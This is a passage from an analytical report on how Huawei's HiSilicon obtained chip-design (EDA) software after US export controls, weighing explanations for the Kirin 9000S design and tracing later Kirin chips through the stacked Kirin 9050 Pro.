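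These measures work best when the new process resembles the one the vendor built the tool for. DIGITIMES Asia reports that SMIC made the Kirin 9000S on N+2, its 7nm-class FinFET process. SMIC's process has its own rules and cells, but tools from 2019 already supported FinFETs and double patterning.

A gate-all-around transistor is a larger change. The simulator needs new equations for the current, the extraction tool needs a new model of the capacitances around the gate, and the layout checker has to recognise a different arrangement of shapes. A foundry can't add all these functions through its rule files. Cadence sold an extended version of its Virtuoso layout program, Virtuoso Advanced Node, for FinFETs and multiple patterning.

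Old tools are also a poor fit for designs that spread one processor's circuits over stacked layers of silicon, because an ordinary layout program places all cells on a single plane. The December 2024 rule, in which BIS began to control software for advanced packages of several chips, gives an idea of what is missing. BIS describes this software as supporting complex 3D floorplans and simulating signal degradation and electromagnetic interference.

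### An illustration: a ten-year licence from 2019

Suppose a chip designer licensed a placement and routing tool for ten years on 1 May 2019, and the tool already supported 7nm. The dates are invented, but DIGITIMES Asia has reported, citing one former employee, that HiSilicon bought ten-year licences that year. Suppose also that the key server keeps working and a domestic foundry is willing to adapt its design kit.

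In August 2023 the key has more than five years left, so the licence still allows the designer to lay out and finish a new FinFET chip for a 7nm-class process, as well as revise older designs. The designer has missed four years of updates, so the chip may be somewhat larger or slower than one made with current tools, and its engineers will have spent more time on workarounds.

In December 2026 the key has about 29 months left. The tool can still do everything it could do in 2019. It may also handle a denser FinFET process if the foundry can write the new rules in a format the tool can read. This becomes harder as the foundry splits layers among more masks, because a router built for two colours may not handle three or four. The tool is unsuitable for a gate-all-around process. If a new processor takes two years to reach tape-out, a project that starts after April 2027 will not finish before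 the key expires.

The tool's key expires at the end of 30 April 2029, and the tool will not start after that without a renewal key, which would require a BIS licence. The designer keeps its code, netlists and finished layouts, and the foundry can keep making chips from them. But the designer can no longer use this tool to correct a mistake or move a design to another process. Because switching tools mid-project is risky, the designer needs to have tried a replacement on real chips before the key expires.

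Whether a licence signed before the listing could have covered the Kirin 9000S depends heavily on its length. A three-year licence signed the day before the listing would have run out in May 2022, about 15 months before the chip went on sale. Tape-out comes months before a phone reaches the shops, so such a licence might just have covered the design. A one-year licence would have ended in May 2020, far too early. Richardson and Aarne cite one source that puts Huawei's typical contracts at one year and another that puts typical licences at three, and they warn that both figures are years old. If HiSilicon used American tools for the Kirin 9000S under valid licences, at least some of those licences were probably longer than usual or perpetual.

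In a report published in early 2020, Cadence warned investors that the restrictions would encourage listed customers to look for substitutes or develop their own. A fixed end date strengthens that incentive, because even a customer satisfied with its old tools knows when it will lose them.

### Licensed designs and HiSilicon's own processor cores

HiSilicon also licensed ready-made circuit designs, known in the industry as intellectual property, or IP, from other companies. The supplier provides files that describe a circuit, such as a processor core or a USB connection, and the customer builds that circuit into its chip. Once the customer has the files, it generally doesn't need a working key each time it manufactures the chip, so the main limits on using the circuit are the contract and the design itself.

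These limits can be strict for smaller blocks. Cadence generally licenses its IP for specific designs, so a customer that wants to reuse a block in its next chip may need a new agreement. Some blocks are also finished layouts for one foundry's process, so a memory interface laid out for TSMC would not work at SMIC without extensive changes. HiSilicon therefore probably had to redesign or replace some of these blocks when it changed foundries, even where it still had the right to use them.

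Huawei's most important licences came from Arm, and they were of two kinds. A core licence provides a finished processor core, like the Cortex cores in HiSilicon's earlier chips. An architecture licence lets the customer design its own cores for Arm's instruction set, the basic commands that phone software uses. Huawei's agreement for the ARMv8 architecture is perpetual, according to Klaehne, writing for the market research firm Counterpoint Research, so Huawei could keep designing ARMv8 cores even if Arm sent it nothing more.

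Arm told its staff to stop working with Huawei after the US restrictions, according to a BBC report based on internal documents and cited in TechNode's *Arm restores ties with Huawei* (2019). In September 2019 Arm confirmed that it would continue to supply Huawei and HiSilicon. A month later it explained that it had reviewed ARMv8-A and the next generation of the architecture and determined that both were "of non-US origin", according to a statement quoted in The Register's *Arm says it can flog chip blueprints to Chinese giant* (2019).

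The next generation, ARMv9, appeared in March 2021. Ian Smythe, an Arm vice president, said it contained some American intellectual property, but less than 25%, and was therefore not subject to US export regulations (Caixin Global, *Arm Says Its Latest Chip Architecture Could Be Made Available to Huawei*, 2021). This is compatible with the 2019 statement, because a British design can include some American work and still fall outside the regulations. For most items going to China, US rules cover a foreign-made product only if more than 25% of its value is controlled US content.

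Both statements are Arm's own assessments, not BIS rulings, although Arm said it had informed the US authorities. They also concern the architecture rather than finished cores. A core designed largely by engineers at Arm's US offices might contain more American technology than the architecture does. Arm also did not say that Huawei had licensed ARMv9. In *What the new Arm v9 architecture means for China* (2021), TechNode noted that Huawei was absent from Arm's presentation of the new architecture and asked whether Huawei could license it.

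HiSilicon already had experience designing its own cores before it urgently needed to replace Arm's. In January 2019, four months before the listing, Huawei introduced the Kunpeng 920, a server processor with Arm-compatible cores that HiSilicon had designed under the name TaiShan. In 2023, testers identified the larger cores in the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor, as TaiShan designs too.

This made HiSilicon less dependent on Arm's newest cores but increased its need for good design software. A company that licenses a finished core receives code that Arm has already tested, whereas one that designs its own has to write the code, check that the core executes every instruction correctly, and tune it for speed and power. That work takes far more simulation and many more rounds of synthesis and layout, which require the kinds of tools that HiSilicon could no longer renew or update.

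## What is known about the tools behind the Kirin 9000S?

No public document identifies the electronic design automation (EDA) software that HiSilicon used to design the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of August 2023. In a webinar soon after the launch, Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, asked "where did the EDA tools come from?" He did not doubt the ability of HiSilicon's designers. Lin reported the question for DIGITIMES Asia in *How did Huawei design its Kirin 9000S chip without American EDA tools?* and added that it did not catch the audience's attention.

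Hutcheson writes in *Huawei Strikes Back* that a phone reached TechInsights' Ottawa offices less than a week after it became available in China. Certain features of the die, the piece of silicon inside the package, identified SMIC as the manufacturer. But Hutcheson told the webinar that there was no way to tell where the design tools came from just by looking at the chip. A finished layout consists only of shapes, and the foundry prints the same shapes whichever program drew them. A complex processor that works suggests that its designers had good tools, but those tools could be American or Chinese, licensed or unlicensed.

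Analysts and journalists have proposed five explanations for how HiSilicon designed the Kirin 9000S. The phone that uses the chip went on sale in August 2023, so HiSilicon must have finished the design by about the start of that year. A plausible explanation can therefore involve only tools that were available to it by then.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find if it were true |
|---|---|
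| HiSilicon used tools it had licensed before the ban | Licence keys that lasted until at least 2022, and a chip that 2019 tools could handle |
| HiSilicon reworked the earlier Kirin 9000 | Large parts that the two designs have in common |
| HiSilicon used domestic tools | A Chinese full flow for 7nm by about 2022 |
| HiSilicon used unlicensed copies | Programs that ran without a valid key from the vendor, and a foundry that did not object |
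| Other companies passed tools to HiSilicon | Sales of American tools to a company with links to Huawei, and perhaps an enforcement case years later |

### Tools licensed before the ban

The only direct testimony comes from an unnamed former employee of HiSilicon's Belgian subsidiary. Paraphrasing the employee, DIGITIMES Asia reported that in 2019, when the ban came in, "they bought an enormous amount of licenses for 10 years", and that the tools supported 7nm at the time. The magazine did not give the employee's job, the vendors, the number of licences or the month of the purchase.

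The claim about 7nm is easy to believe, because HiSilicon was already designing 7nm chips such as the Ascend 910. Huawei also had a motive to stock up, since US controls had hit ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, in 2018, as Richardson and Aarne mention. That gave Huawei about a year's warning that it might lose its own supply.

It is less clear that an engineer in Belgium would know about the purchase. *HiSilicon Technologies Co. Ltd. solves license server management problem*, an undated case study from a software vendor, describes licence servers at Huawei's Shenzhen headquarters that served design teams in several countries. A failure there could stop work for a whole day. The engineer may therefore have used the same pool of licences as colleagues in China and might well have heard how long the licences would last, but might also have been repeating office talk. The case study adds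 that HiSilicon's new management software recorded how much each tool was used, to help forecast how many licences the company needed. If HiSilicon decided to buy in bulk, it probably had good figures to work from.

Ten years is far longer than the one-year and three-year terms that Richardson and Aarne cite as typical. The market research firm TrendForce, citing the Chinese technology site Mydrivers, says Synopsys contracts last two to three and a half years. A three-and-a-half-year contract signed the day before the listing would have lasted until mid-November 2022, perhaps just long enough to design the Kirin 9000S. But these are ordinary contract terms, and a customer that expected to lose its supplier would have had good reason to ask for a longer one.

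Another detail from TrendForce is harder to reconcile with the testimony. Synopsys usually issues a new licence key each year. If HiSilicon had signed a ten-year contract on those terms, its last key would have expired by about May 2020, and Synopsys would have needed a BIS licence to send another. The purchase would have helped with the Kirin 9000S only if the vendor had delivered long-lasting keys at the start. A buyer stocking up against a ban would surely have insisted on this, but no second source confirms that HiSilicon did or that a vendor agreed.

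A vendor could lawfully sell HiSilicon a ten-year software licence in April 2019, but by June it needed a BIS licence to do so. The employee's account, as DIGITIMES Asia reports it, is consistent with either month.

Vendors' filings do little to settle the matter because they describe contracts in general, not each customer's terms. Synopsys' *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for the 2020 financial year states that the company could not ship products or provide support to listed entities. This is better evidence of a cut-off than the press reports of 2019, but it concerns new deliveries and support, not the programs and licence keys a customer already had. When Washington restricted sales to all of China in 2025, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard*, citing the Financial Times, also said that customers would probably be able to keep using the software they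 had.

Richardson and Aarne also report a rumour that Huawei signed a multi-year contract just before the export controls of 2022. They present it as a possible case of legally purchased software, but by August 2022 Huawei had been on the Entity List for more than three years, so an American vendor without a BIS licence could not have sold to it legally. The rumour may be a garbled version of the 2019 purchase, or it may concern another company that bought on Huawei's behalf. As it stands, it doesn't support the idea that HiSilicon had valid licences.

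### The Kirin 9000 as a starting point

Eric Chen, an analyst at DIGITIMES Research, suggested that HiSilicon could have taken a simpler route by upgrading its previous flagship, the Kirin 9000, and adjusting it for SMIC, since it could already design 7nm chips before the ban.

TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* calls the chip a variant of the Kirin 9000 and notes that its die has markings similar to those in Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021. These markings are weak evidence that Huawei reused an earlier design, because a company can keep a project name while replacing most of the circuits.

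HiSilicon replaced some important Arm designs with its own. According to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Huawei's New SoC Features Processor Cores Designed In-House*, the Kirin 9000 relied entirely on Arm for its processor cores and graphics. In the Kirin 9000S, four of the eight processor cores contain Huawei's own designs, and the graphics processor is also HiSilicon's. People with direct knowledge of the work said that the company had adapted the new cores from its server chips. HiSilicon therefore reused a good deal of existing design work, but some of it came from a different product line.

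HiSilicon could not have reused the layout in any case. Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* confirms that the two chips were fabricated differently, as expected after the move from TSMC to SMIC. HiSilicon could keep its code and tests for unchanged blocks, but it still had to map that code onto SMIC's cells, place and route them, extract the wires' resistance and capacitance, and repeat the sign-off.

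Reuse therefore explains how a company with ageing tools could finish a large processor in the time available, because it reduces new coding and testing, which are a large part of the work. But even if most of the code was old, reuse does not explain which programs produced the new layout, and Hutcheson's question remains open.

### Domestic tools

In the report excerpted by Slashdot, Hutcheson says that Huawei might have got its tools illicitly, but that "more probably the Chinese developed their own EDA tools". Hutcheson's remark does not compare domestic tools with the older American tools that HiSilicon had bought lawfully.

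Hutcheson said in the webinar that when Huawei lost access to Android, it produced its own phone operating system in about 13 or 14 months, and that it might have made similar progress with design tools. The comparison shows that Huawei can organise a large software project quickly. But a design tool also has to work with a foundry's confidential process data, and some of its errors appear only when a manufactured chip fails. Developing such a tool takes time and several generations of chips, however many programmers a company hires.

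The public claims of the period don't describe a full flow of Chinese design tools for 7nm chips. In March 2023, Huawei said it had tools for chips as advanced as 14nm and planned to verify them that year, according to TechCentral's *Huawei touts progress in chip design work* (2023). By then the design of the Kirin 9000S was almost certainly complete. Richardson and Aarne credit Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor, with a full flow only at 28nm.

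DIGITIMES Asia reports bolder claims from two Chinese vendors. Empyrean claimed in 2023 to support 7nm fully, and Primarius claimed to support 7nm, 5nm and 3nm. The different figures for Empyrean don't necessarily conflict, because a vendor's tools can all support 7nm without covering every step of chip design. Dai Wenliang, co-founder of the Chinese vendor Xpeedic, was more modest, saying that China had the talent to produce competitive tools for specific and niche applications.

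HiSilicon may well have used Chinese programs for some steps in designing the Kirin 9000S. To design the whole chip with them, Huawei would have needed tools at least a generation ahead of those it had announced, and would have had to use them for its most important phone before it had finished verifying its 14nm tools. Huawei may have kept better tools secret, but there is no positive evidence that it did.

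### Unlicensed copies

DIGITIMES Asia cites unnamed industry experts who think Huawei may have used pirated design software. Richardson and Aarne examine three routes (hacking, loopholes in the rules, and shell companies or other intermediaries) and consider hacking the least likely.

Richardson and Aarne take their main argument from Chinese online writers, who say that cracking an advanced design tool achieves little because the tool must match the foundry's frequently updated design kit. According to these writers, each update also checks the customer's software licence, so a designer without a current one soon falls behind on updates, and the foundry notices when it receives the design. Richardson and Aarne estimate that private individuals cannot pirate tools for anything more advanced than 28nm, but they leave open whether a company with Huawei's resources could.

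This argument depends on the foundry cooperating with the vendor. TSMC works closely with the American vendors and would have good reason to turn such a customer away. SMIC, which is itself on the Entity List, has little reason to enforce a Synopsys licence against its own customer. Richardson and Aarne recognise this limit, since they apply the argument to manufacturers that care about piracy, such as TSMC. If SMIC's kit contained a licence check, SMIC could presumably remove it.

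The technical premise is also doubtful. A design kit is mainly data that the tools read, and the vendor's program normally checks the license key. Frequent kit updates make an old program harder to use whether or not it is licensed, so they are almost as much evidence against the use of licensed versions that no longer get updates as against the use of pirated ones.

Richardson and Aarne also point to a legal deterrent. Huawei sells products abroad, where a vendor could sue it for using pirated software. That risk is real, but the vendor would need records or a witness, because it could not prove piracy from the chip itself.

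There is very little evidence that anyone used pirated design software for the Kirin 9000S. Richardson and Aarne say another chip company, InnoGrit, hacked Synopsys licence keys, so even a leading vendor's protection can fail. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Synopsys warns investors that others may illegally copy its products. It also reports several incidents in which outsiders, including some it suspects of working for states, gained access to its own or its customers' confidential information. Neither the InnoGrit case nor these disclosures concern HiSilicon.

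HiSilicon already had lawful copies of nearly all the design software it needed. If it found a way to keep running them after their licence keys expired, that would be unlicensed use, even without a stolen program. An outsider could hardly tell this from use under a ten-year licence, since the programs and the resulting chip would be the same.

### Supply through intermediaries

The Entity List bars Huawei from American design tools for any kind of transistor. DIGITIMES Asia argues that the necessary tools were readily available in China because only tools for GAAFET transistors are under embargo and SMIC's N+2 process uses FinFETs. This is true for most Chinese chip designers but not for Huawei, and the article later acknowledges that suppliers should not deal with Huawei.

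Many companies in China could lawfully buy a current FinFET tool from Synopsys or Cadence, so a copy could have reached HiSilicon from many places. Richardson and Aarne think shell companies and other intermediaries are probably the most prominent way around the controls, because such companies are quick to set up and BIS has few resources to find them.

That judgement is about Chinese companies in general. Richardson and Aarne give two examples involving Huawei. The first is Huawei's failed attempt to arrange joint development with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, which they describe as a way to share design-tool licences. The attempt suggests that Huawei was looking for other sources of tools, but it supplied none. The second is speculation that Synopsys took part in a Chinese joint venture, AMEDAC, in September 2019 so that it could plausibly deny selling to listed companies.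 They give no evidence that any software reached Huawei this way.

US court records show that indirect supply can go on for years. *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* dates the conspiracy to supply the National University of Defense Technology, through an alias and Phytium, from February 2015 to April 2021. According to the US Department of Justice, one clear sign was in Cadence's customer database, which placed the alias at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, while the university had a campus address at 54 Deya Road in the same city. BIS added the alias to the Entity List only in June 2022, more than seven years after the university. Cadence admitted 56 violations in its settlement with BIS. The case is evidence about how well the controls work, but because the customer was a military university, it doesn't show where HiSilicon got its tools.

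The Commerce Department's investigation of Synopsys is more relevant. In a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2022), unnamed people familiar with the matter described an allegation that Synopsys and its Chinese affiliates had given HiSilicon chip designs as well as software, for production at SMIC. HiSilicon designed the Kirin 9000S and SMIC made it, and the report appeared 16 months before the phone. If investigators had confirmed the allegation, it would be the best evidence for any of the five explanations.

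US authorities have not publicly charged Synopsys. BIS said at the time that it makes any enforcement action public after the investigation ends. Synopsys said in its 2022 annual report that it believed it was in full compliance. Its filing for the quarter to July 2026 still mentions BIS subpoenas about "certain Chinese entities", but the section on legal proceedings contains no export case. More than four years without a public charge makes the allegation only somewhat less likely, because BIS settled with Cadence in 2025, nearly five years after the last sale through the alias.

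### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. HiSilicon could have started from existing code, laid out the new chip with an American tool from 2019 and checked parts of it with Chinese software. If some license keys expired before the design was complete, it could have finished with unlicensed copies or another company's tools. The claim that HiSilicon designed the entire chip with domestic tools is compatible only with the reuse of earlier designs, and the evidence for that claim is poor.

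The best-supported account is that HiSilicon relied mainly on American tools it already had in 2019 and saved work by reusing its own designs. The company had nearly complete sets of tools from two vendors, had used them for 7nm chips, and needed them for another 7nm-class FinFET process. The Belgian testimony fits this account but isn't its only support, because the installed programs would have been the obvious place to start even without a ten-year purchase.

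Whether HiSilicon had the legal right to use the software is much less certain. It almost certainly still had the programs in 2022, but the only evidence that it had valid licence keys is one former employee's statement. If that statement is wrong and the usual contract terms applied, HiSilicon probably either had some perpetual licences or used at least part of the software without permission.

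## What have HiSilicon's chips since 2020 shown about its ability to design?

Analysts' results show that since 2020 HiSilicon has kept designing large, working processors with its own cores, and has improved them in most generations. Analysts can measure a chip's speed and work out which factory made it, but they can't tell which design software HiSilicon used. The chips are still much slower than the best from Apple and Qualcomm, and they use more power. SMIC's manufacturing and HiSilicon's core designs both contribute to that gap, but the most detailed public teardown does not measure how much each contributes.

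### The Kirin chips from 2020 to 2025

The Kirin 9000, released in October 2020, was the last flagship Kirin made by TSMC. According to Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost*, it has 15.3 billion transistors and was made on the same 5nm process as Apple's M1. When TSMC stopped deliveries, Huawei had no comparable factory to replace it. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) write in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei put Qualcomm processors in its flagship phones and that export controls limited these to 4G versions.

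The Kirin 9000S ended that gap in August 2023, but it was not a fast chip. In HotHardware's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro With Kirin 9000S Tested*, the phone finished behind Samsung's 2020 Galaxy S20 Ultra in Geekbench 6, a test of general processor speed. TSMC made the Samsung phone's Snapdragon 865 processor on its 7nm line, nominally the same generation of technology as the Kirin's.

The Kirin 9010 appeared in the Pura 70 phones in April 2024 with single-digit percentage CPU gains, which *Huawei's new Kirin 9010 brings minor CPU improvements* attributes to slightly higher clock speeds. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* describes the Kirin 9020, released that autumn, as an incremental improvement on the same N+2 process, but with notable changes to the floorplan, the division of the chip's area among its blocks. A new floorplan requires new placement, routing and sign-off, so HiSilicon had a working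 set of layout tools in 2024, whatever their origin.

The Kirin 9030 of November 2025 was the first chip made on a new process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as SMIC's N+3. N+3 is a denser version of the 7nm-class technology but still falls well short of the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

| Chip | First phone | Foundry and process | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
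| Kirin 9000 | Mate 40, October 2020 | TSMC 5nm | Arm cores and graphics |
| Kirin 9000S | Mate 60 Pro, August 2023 | SMIC N+2 | HiSilicon's own large cores and graphics |
| Kirin 9010 | Pura 70, April 2024 | SMIC N+2 | Slightly faster |
| Kirin 9020 | Mate 70, November 2024 | SMIC N+2 | New floorplan |
| Kirin 9030 | Mate 80, November 2025 | SMIC N+3 | More cores and larger caches in the same area |
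| Kirin 9050 Pro | Mate XT 2, September 2026 | Probably SMIC N+3 and N+2 | Two stacked dies |

Clock speeds have risen little across the Kirin chips made by SMIC. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), by Huawei's semiconductor chief He Tingbo, lists the fastest core at 2.6 GHz in the 9000S and 2.75 GHz in the 9030 Pro, a gain of about 6% in two years. The Kirin 9000 ran at about 3.1 GHz in 2020.

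### How much is design and how much is manufacture

A chip can be slow because its designers arranged the circuits poorly or because the factory's transistors and wires are slow. The best way to separate the two causes is to keep the design fixed and change the manufacturing process. The Kirin 9020 and 9030 come close to this, though only for a comparison between SMIC's own processes. Ahmad and Wagner found that a medium-sized core is almost unchanged between the two chips but about 22% smaller in the 9030. They attribute most of the reduction to the move from SMIC's N+2 process to N+3, and the rest, probably, to better layout.

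HiSilicon used the saved area for more hardware. The 9030 has a fourth medium core, larger caches and six graphics units instead of the 9020's four, on a die of nearly the same size, about 140 mm². Its graphics processor is 70% to 79% faster than the 9020's in two standard tests. Having 50% more graphics units and an 11% higher clock speed would alone make it about 67% faster, so most of the gain came from having room for more units.

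The medium core does 17% more integer work per clock cycle than its predecessor, and the smallest cores do 14% more. These gains are evidence of better design, because a denser process doesn't by itself change how much a core does per cycle, and Ahmad and Wagner credit them to changes in the cores. But the medium core's power use rose faster than its integer speed, making it 7% less efficient at integer work, and neither type of core could hold its rated maximum frequency.

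Against competitors, a core's speed is roughly the work it does per tick multiplied by the number of ticks per second. This makes it possible to split the measured gap:

| Competing core | Total speed compared with the Kirin 9030's fastest core | Work per tick | Clock speed implied by the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1, 2020 | 1.57 times | 1.35 times | 1.16 times |
| Apple M5 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.69 times |

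Apple's M1 is the more informative comparison for HiSilicon because it was made on the same process as the Kirin 9000. At a similar power of about 4.5 watts, most of the M1's lead comes from doing more work per clock cycle, which depends mainly on design. Clock speed matters slightly more in the comparison with the newer M5.

Both columns reflect HiSilicon's design as well as SMIC's manufacturing. A core that does a lot per tick needs many transistors, which are easier to fit on a chip made with a dense process. Clock speed depends on the factory, but also on how well the designers and their layout tools shorten the slowest path through the circuit. Ahmad and Wagner blame both the process and the core designs, without saying how much each contributes. They rate the fastest core as roughly equal, per tick, to Arm's Cortex-X2 of 2021, and call matching older high-end cores in this way a genuine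 design achievement. Power is the worse problem. One of Apple's small, low-power cores is 20% faster than Huawei's largest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's.

They also compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, an older process that they examined in a cheap MediaTek phone chip. By their measure, N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for N6. So SMIC has caught up in density with a process several generations behind TSMC's best. The comparison covers only dimensions, and it can't show whether SMIC's transistors switch as fast as TSMC's because the MediaTek chip has small, slow cores by design.

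In their teardown of the 9030, Ahmad and Wagner found a single library of logic cells, with two fins per transistor. TSMC's N6 also offers a faster three-fin library, which designers use on the paths that limit clock speed. Ahmad and Wagner think the narrower choice probably reflects SMIC's smaller customer base and the constraints on China's design-tool industry. If so, weak tool support made the chip somewhat slower. However, they sampled only parts of the die and may have missed a second library, and a foundry with few customers might not develop one even with perfect tools.

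The other detail is how N+3's wires are patterned. The narrowest metal layer needs quadruple patterning, which old routing tools might not handle. But that layer runs inside the cells, where the routing program does little. The layers above it, which connect the cells, appear to need only double patterning, and American tools already supported that in 2019. A designer with frozen versions of those tools could therefore probably route a chip for N+3, if SMIC supplied the finished cells and suitable rule files.

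Ahmad and Wagner go further and treat the 9000S, 9010 and 9020 as clear evidence that Huawei already had domestic tools. The chips don't prove this, for the reason Hutcheson gave about the 9000S.

### What Huawei stacked in the Kirin 9050 Pro

HiSilicon had no denser process available, so it split the circuits of one processor across stacked layers of silicon, a design Huawei calls LogicFolding. The first product to use it is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched on 7 September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone.

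He uses the example of the slowest path between two registers, which limits the clock speed. On a flat chip, some gates on that path may lie far apart, and the long wire between them delays the signal. Putting some of the gates on a second layer directly above or below shortens the wire. The factory joins the two layers by hybrid bonding, which presses the copper contacts of one wafer directly onto those of another. In this chip the contacts are 1.5 micrometres apart, about twice the spacing of the top metal wires. He wants to make the two spacings more similar, because the wires otherwise have to fan out at the joint, which wastes space.

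He reports about 30% less wire on a representative core and a maximum clock nearly 13% higher. A gain of that size is physically reasonable, as the multiplier path in the first section illustrates. Its invented delays totaled 480 picoseconds, 110 of them in the wires. Making every wire on the path 30% shorter would cut the wire delay to 77 picoseconds if delay grows in proportion to length, or to 54 if it grows with the square of length. The clock could then run 7% faster in the first case and 13% faster in the second.

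Most of the benefit can go into saving power instead. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* summarises the July version of He's paper, in which the core does the same work as the 9030 Pro's at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1. The energy of switching a circuit rises with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would save about a third. The total saving that He claims is 41%, and the rest would have to come from reducing the electrical load, such as by using shorter wires and fewer clock buffers.

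Critics of stacking worry most about heat, since two active layers share one surface for cooling. According to Deng (2026), in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*, the July paper reports 5.6% less power per unit of area than the old chip. That agrees with TechSoda's figures of 62.5% of the old area and 59% of the old power. But the test ran the new chip at the old chip's performance level and at a room temperature of 25°C, so it doesn't show how hot the new chip gets at full speed in a closed phone. ChinaXiv, the Chinese preprint server that hosts these papers, also lists a 4 September paper by He on heat (*韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破*, 2026), which again relies on tests at equal performance.

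Other figures in Huawei's publicity are less consistent. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) reports the claim that, at comparable performance, the graphics processor uses 58% less power than before and the main cores 41% less. In November, 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) quoted official efficiency gains of 45% for graphics and 41% for the large cores. These figures can't describe the same measurement, because a core that does the same work with 41% less power is about 69% more efficient. Huawei may have tested under different conditions, or somebody may have confused a power reduction with an efficiency gain.

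The most widely repeated figure, 42% higher performance, comes from Huawei's comparison of the whole Mate XT 2 phone with the Mate XTs (TechNode, 2026). Li and Ma report that the company credited software and cloud computing as well as the chip. The Mate XTs came out before the Kirin 9030 existed, so the comparison skips a chip generation. For the Mate 90 line of October 2026, whose predecessor did have the 9030, Huawei claimed a 31% gain for the top models, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

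### What the teardowns found

Within a month of the launch, the technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice apart a Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the laboratory found two dies bonded face to face. The upper die does the computing, and the lower one holds cache memory, input and output circuits and the generators for the clock signals. About 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die to bring in power and signals, and the empty margins around them take up about 8% of its usable area.

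The Kirin's lower die is mostly cache and input/output, which leads Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, to ask how much logic the chip really stacks. This arrangement is more modest than the name LogicFolding suggests, and the chip designer AMD already sells processors with a cache die bonded to a computing die.

Bùi writes that HiSilicon split each major block across both dies, whereas AMD moved only a large shared cache to the lower one. In HiSilicon's fastest core, the first- and second-level caches lie directly beneath the circuits that load and store data. The bonds between the dies are also much denser than AMD's. Huawei counts more than 50 million of them, about 5 million of which carry signals, according to 凤凰网科技. The designers had to meet timing requirements on paths that cross from one die to the other and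 back, even though the two dies may be made on different processes.

The physical findings are compatible with He's account. He defines LogicFolding to include memory as well as logic, and calls this first version deliberately conservative, with folding only along selected critical paths. The teardown supports extensive stacking of memory under logic. It is harder to tell from a photograph of the die whether HiSilicon also split chains of logic gates between the layers, and how often. The difference matters for the design tools because layout software can place a cache block under a core much more easily than it can distribute individual cells over two layers.

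Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes were used for the two dies. Bùi gives N+3 for the upper die and N+2 for the lower. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives the same pair, but takes it from a social media user who studied die photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights. The identification is plausible, and He's paper says that bonded wafers can come from different nodes, but the evidence is weaker than TechInsights' measurements of the 9030.

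Kurnal's photographs also show that each die measures 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 120.65 mm², so the pair uses 241 mm² of silicon, roughly 70% more than the Kirin 9030. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told reporters that advanced chip capacity in China remained very limited and that phone chips compete with Ascend chips for it, according to AsiaOne. Huawei put the 9050 Pro only in its most expensive Mate 90 models. The ordinary Mate 90 has a Kirin 9030 and the Mate 90 Pro has a Kirin 9035, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026).

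Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst quoted by Li and Ma, thought the finished chip could match the current flagships of Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. The research firm Bernstein, cited by IT之家, estimated that it narrowed the technical gap with Apple from about four years to about three. Bernstein's estimate is more credible, because the 9030 was far behind in independent tests and Huawei itself claims only a 13% higher clock speed.

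### Is 238 million a total or an increase?

Reports of the chip's density differ. The Next Web's *Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ returns from seven years in the shadows* says the design adds 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Chu gives 238 million as the total, an increase of 28%.

The figure is a total. In He's paper, it is 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 million for its successor. The increase is 83 million, or 53.5%, which Huawei sometimes rounds to 55%. Chu's 28% would imply about 186 million for the older chip, a number that does not appear in the paper.

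Nobody counted these transistors. He calculated the density from the size of a logic cell:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

In an independent teardown of the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch (the distance from one transistor gate to the next) of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 228 nanometres. With these measurements, He's formula gives about 154 million transistors per square millimetre, almost exactly Huawei's starting figure of 155 million. The formula assumes that cells fill the chip completely, but He notes that they fill 68% of the area in Kirin chips, which would reduce Huawei's figure to about 105 million.

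Foundries usually quote a weighted average over two typical cells, and by that method the Kirin 9030 has 113.4 million. The 238 million figure also counts transistors on two layers but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner point out that AMD's stacked MI450X would reach 460 million by Huawei's method. The 53.5% is thus a real gain in how many transistors fit on a given area of the phone's circuit board, but not in how many SMIC can fit on a given area of wafer, and each Kirin now needs two pieces of wafer.

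The paper by He doesn't explain how the formula applies to a stack. A complete second layer made on N+2 would add about 126 million and bring the total to 280 million, so the calculation must discount the lower layer somehow.

### The Ascend chips and the dies from TSMC

The AI processors were different after 2020 because some of their silicon still came from Taiwan. TSMC had made the original 2019 Ascend 910 on its 7nm technology. When Huawei released the Ascend 910B some years later, the direct product rule should have left SMIC as the only realistic manufacturer.

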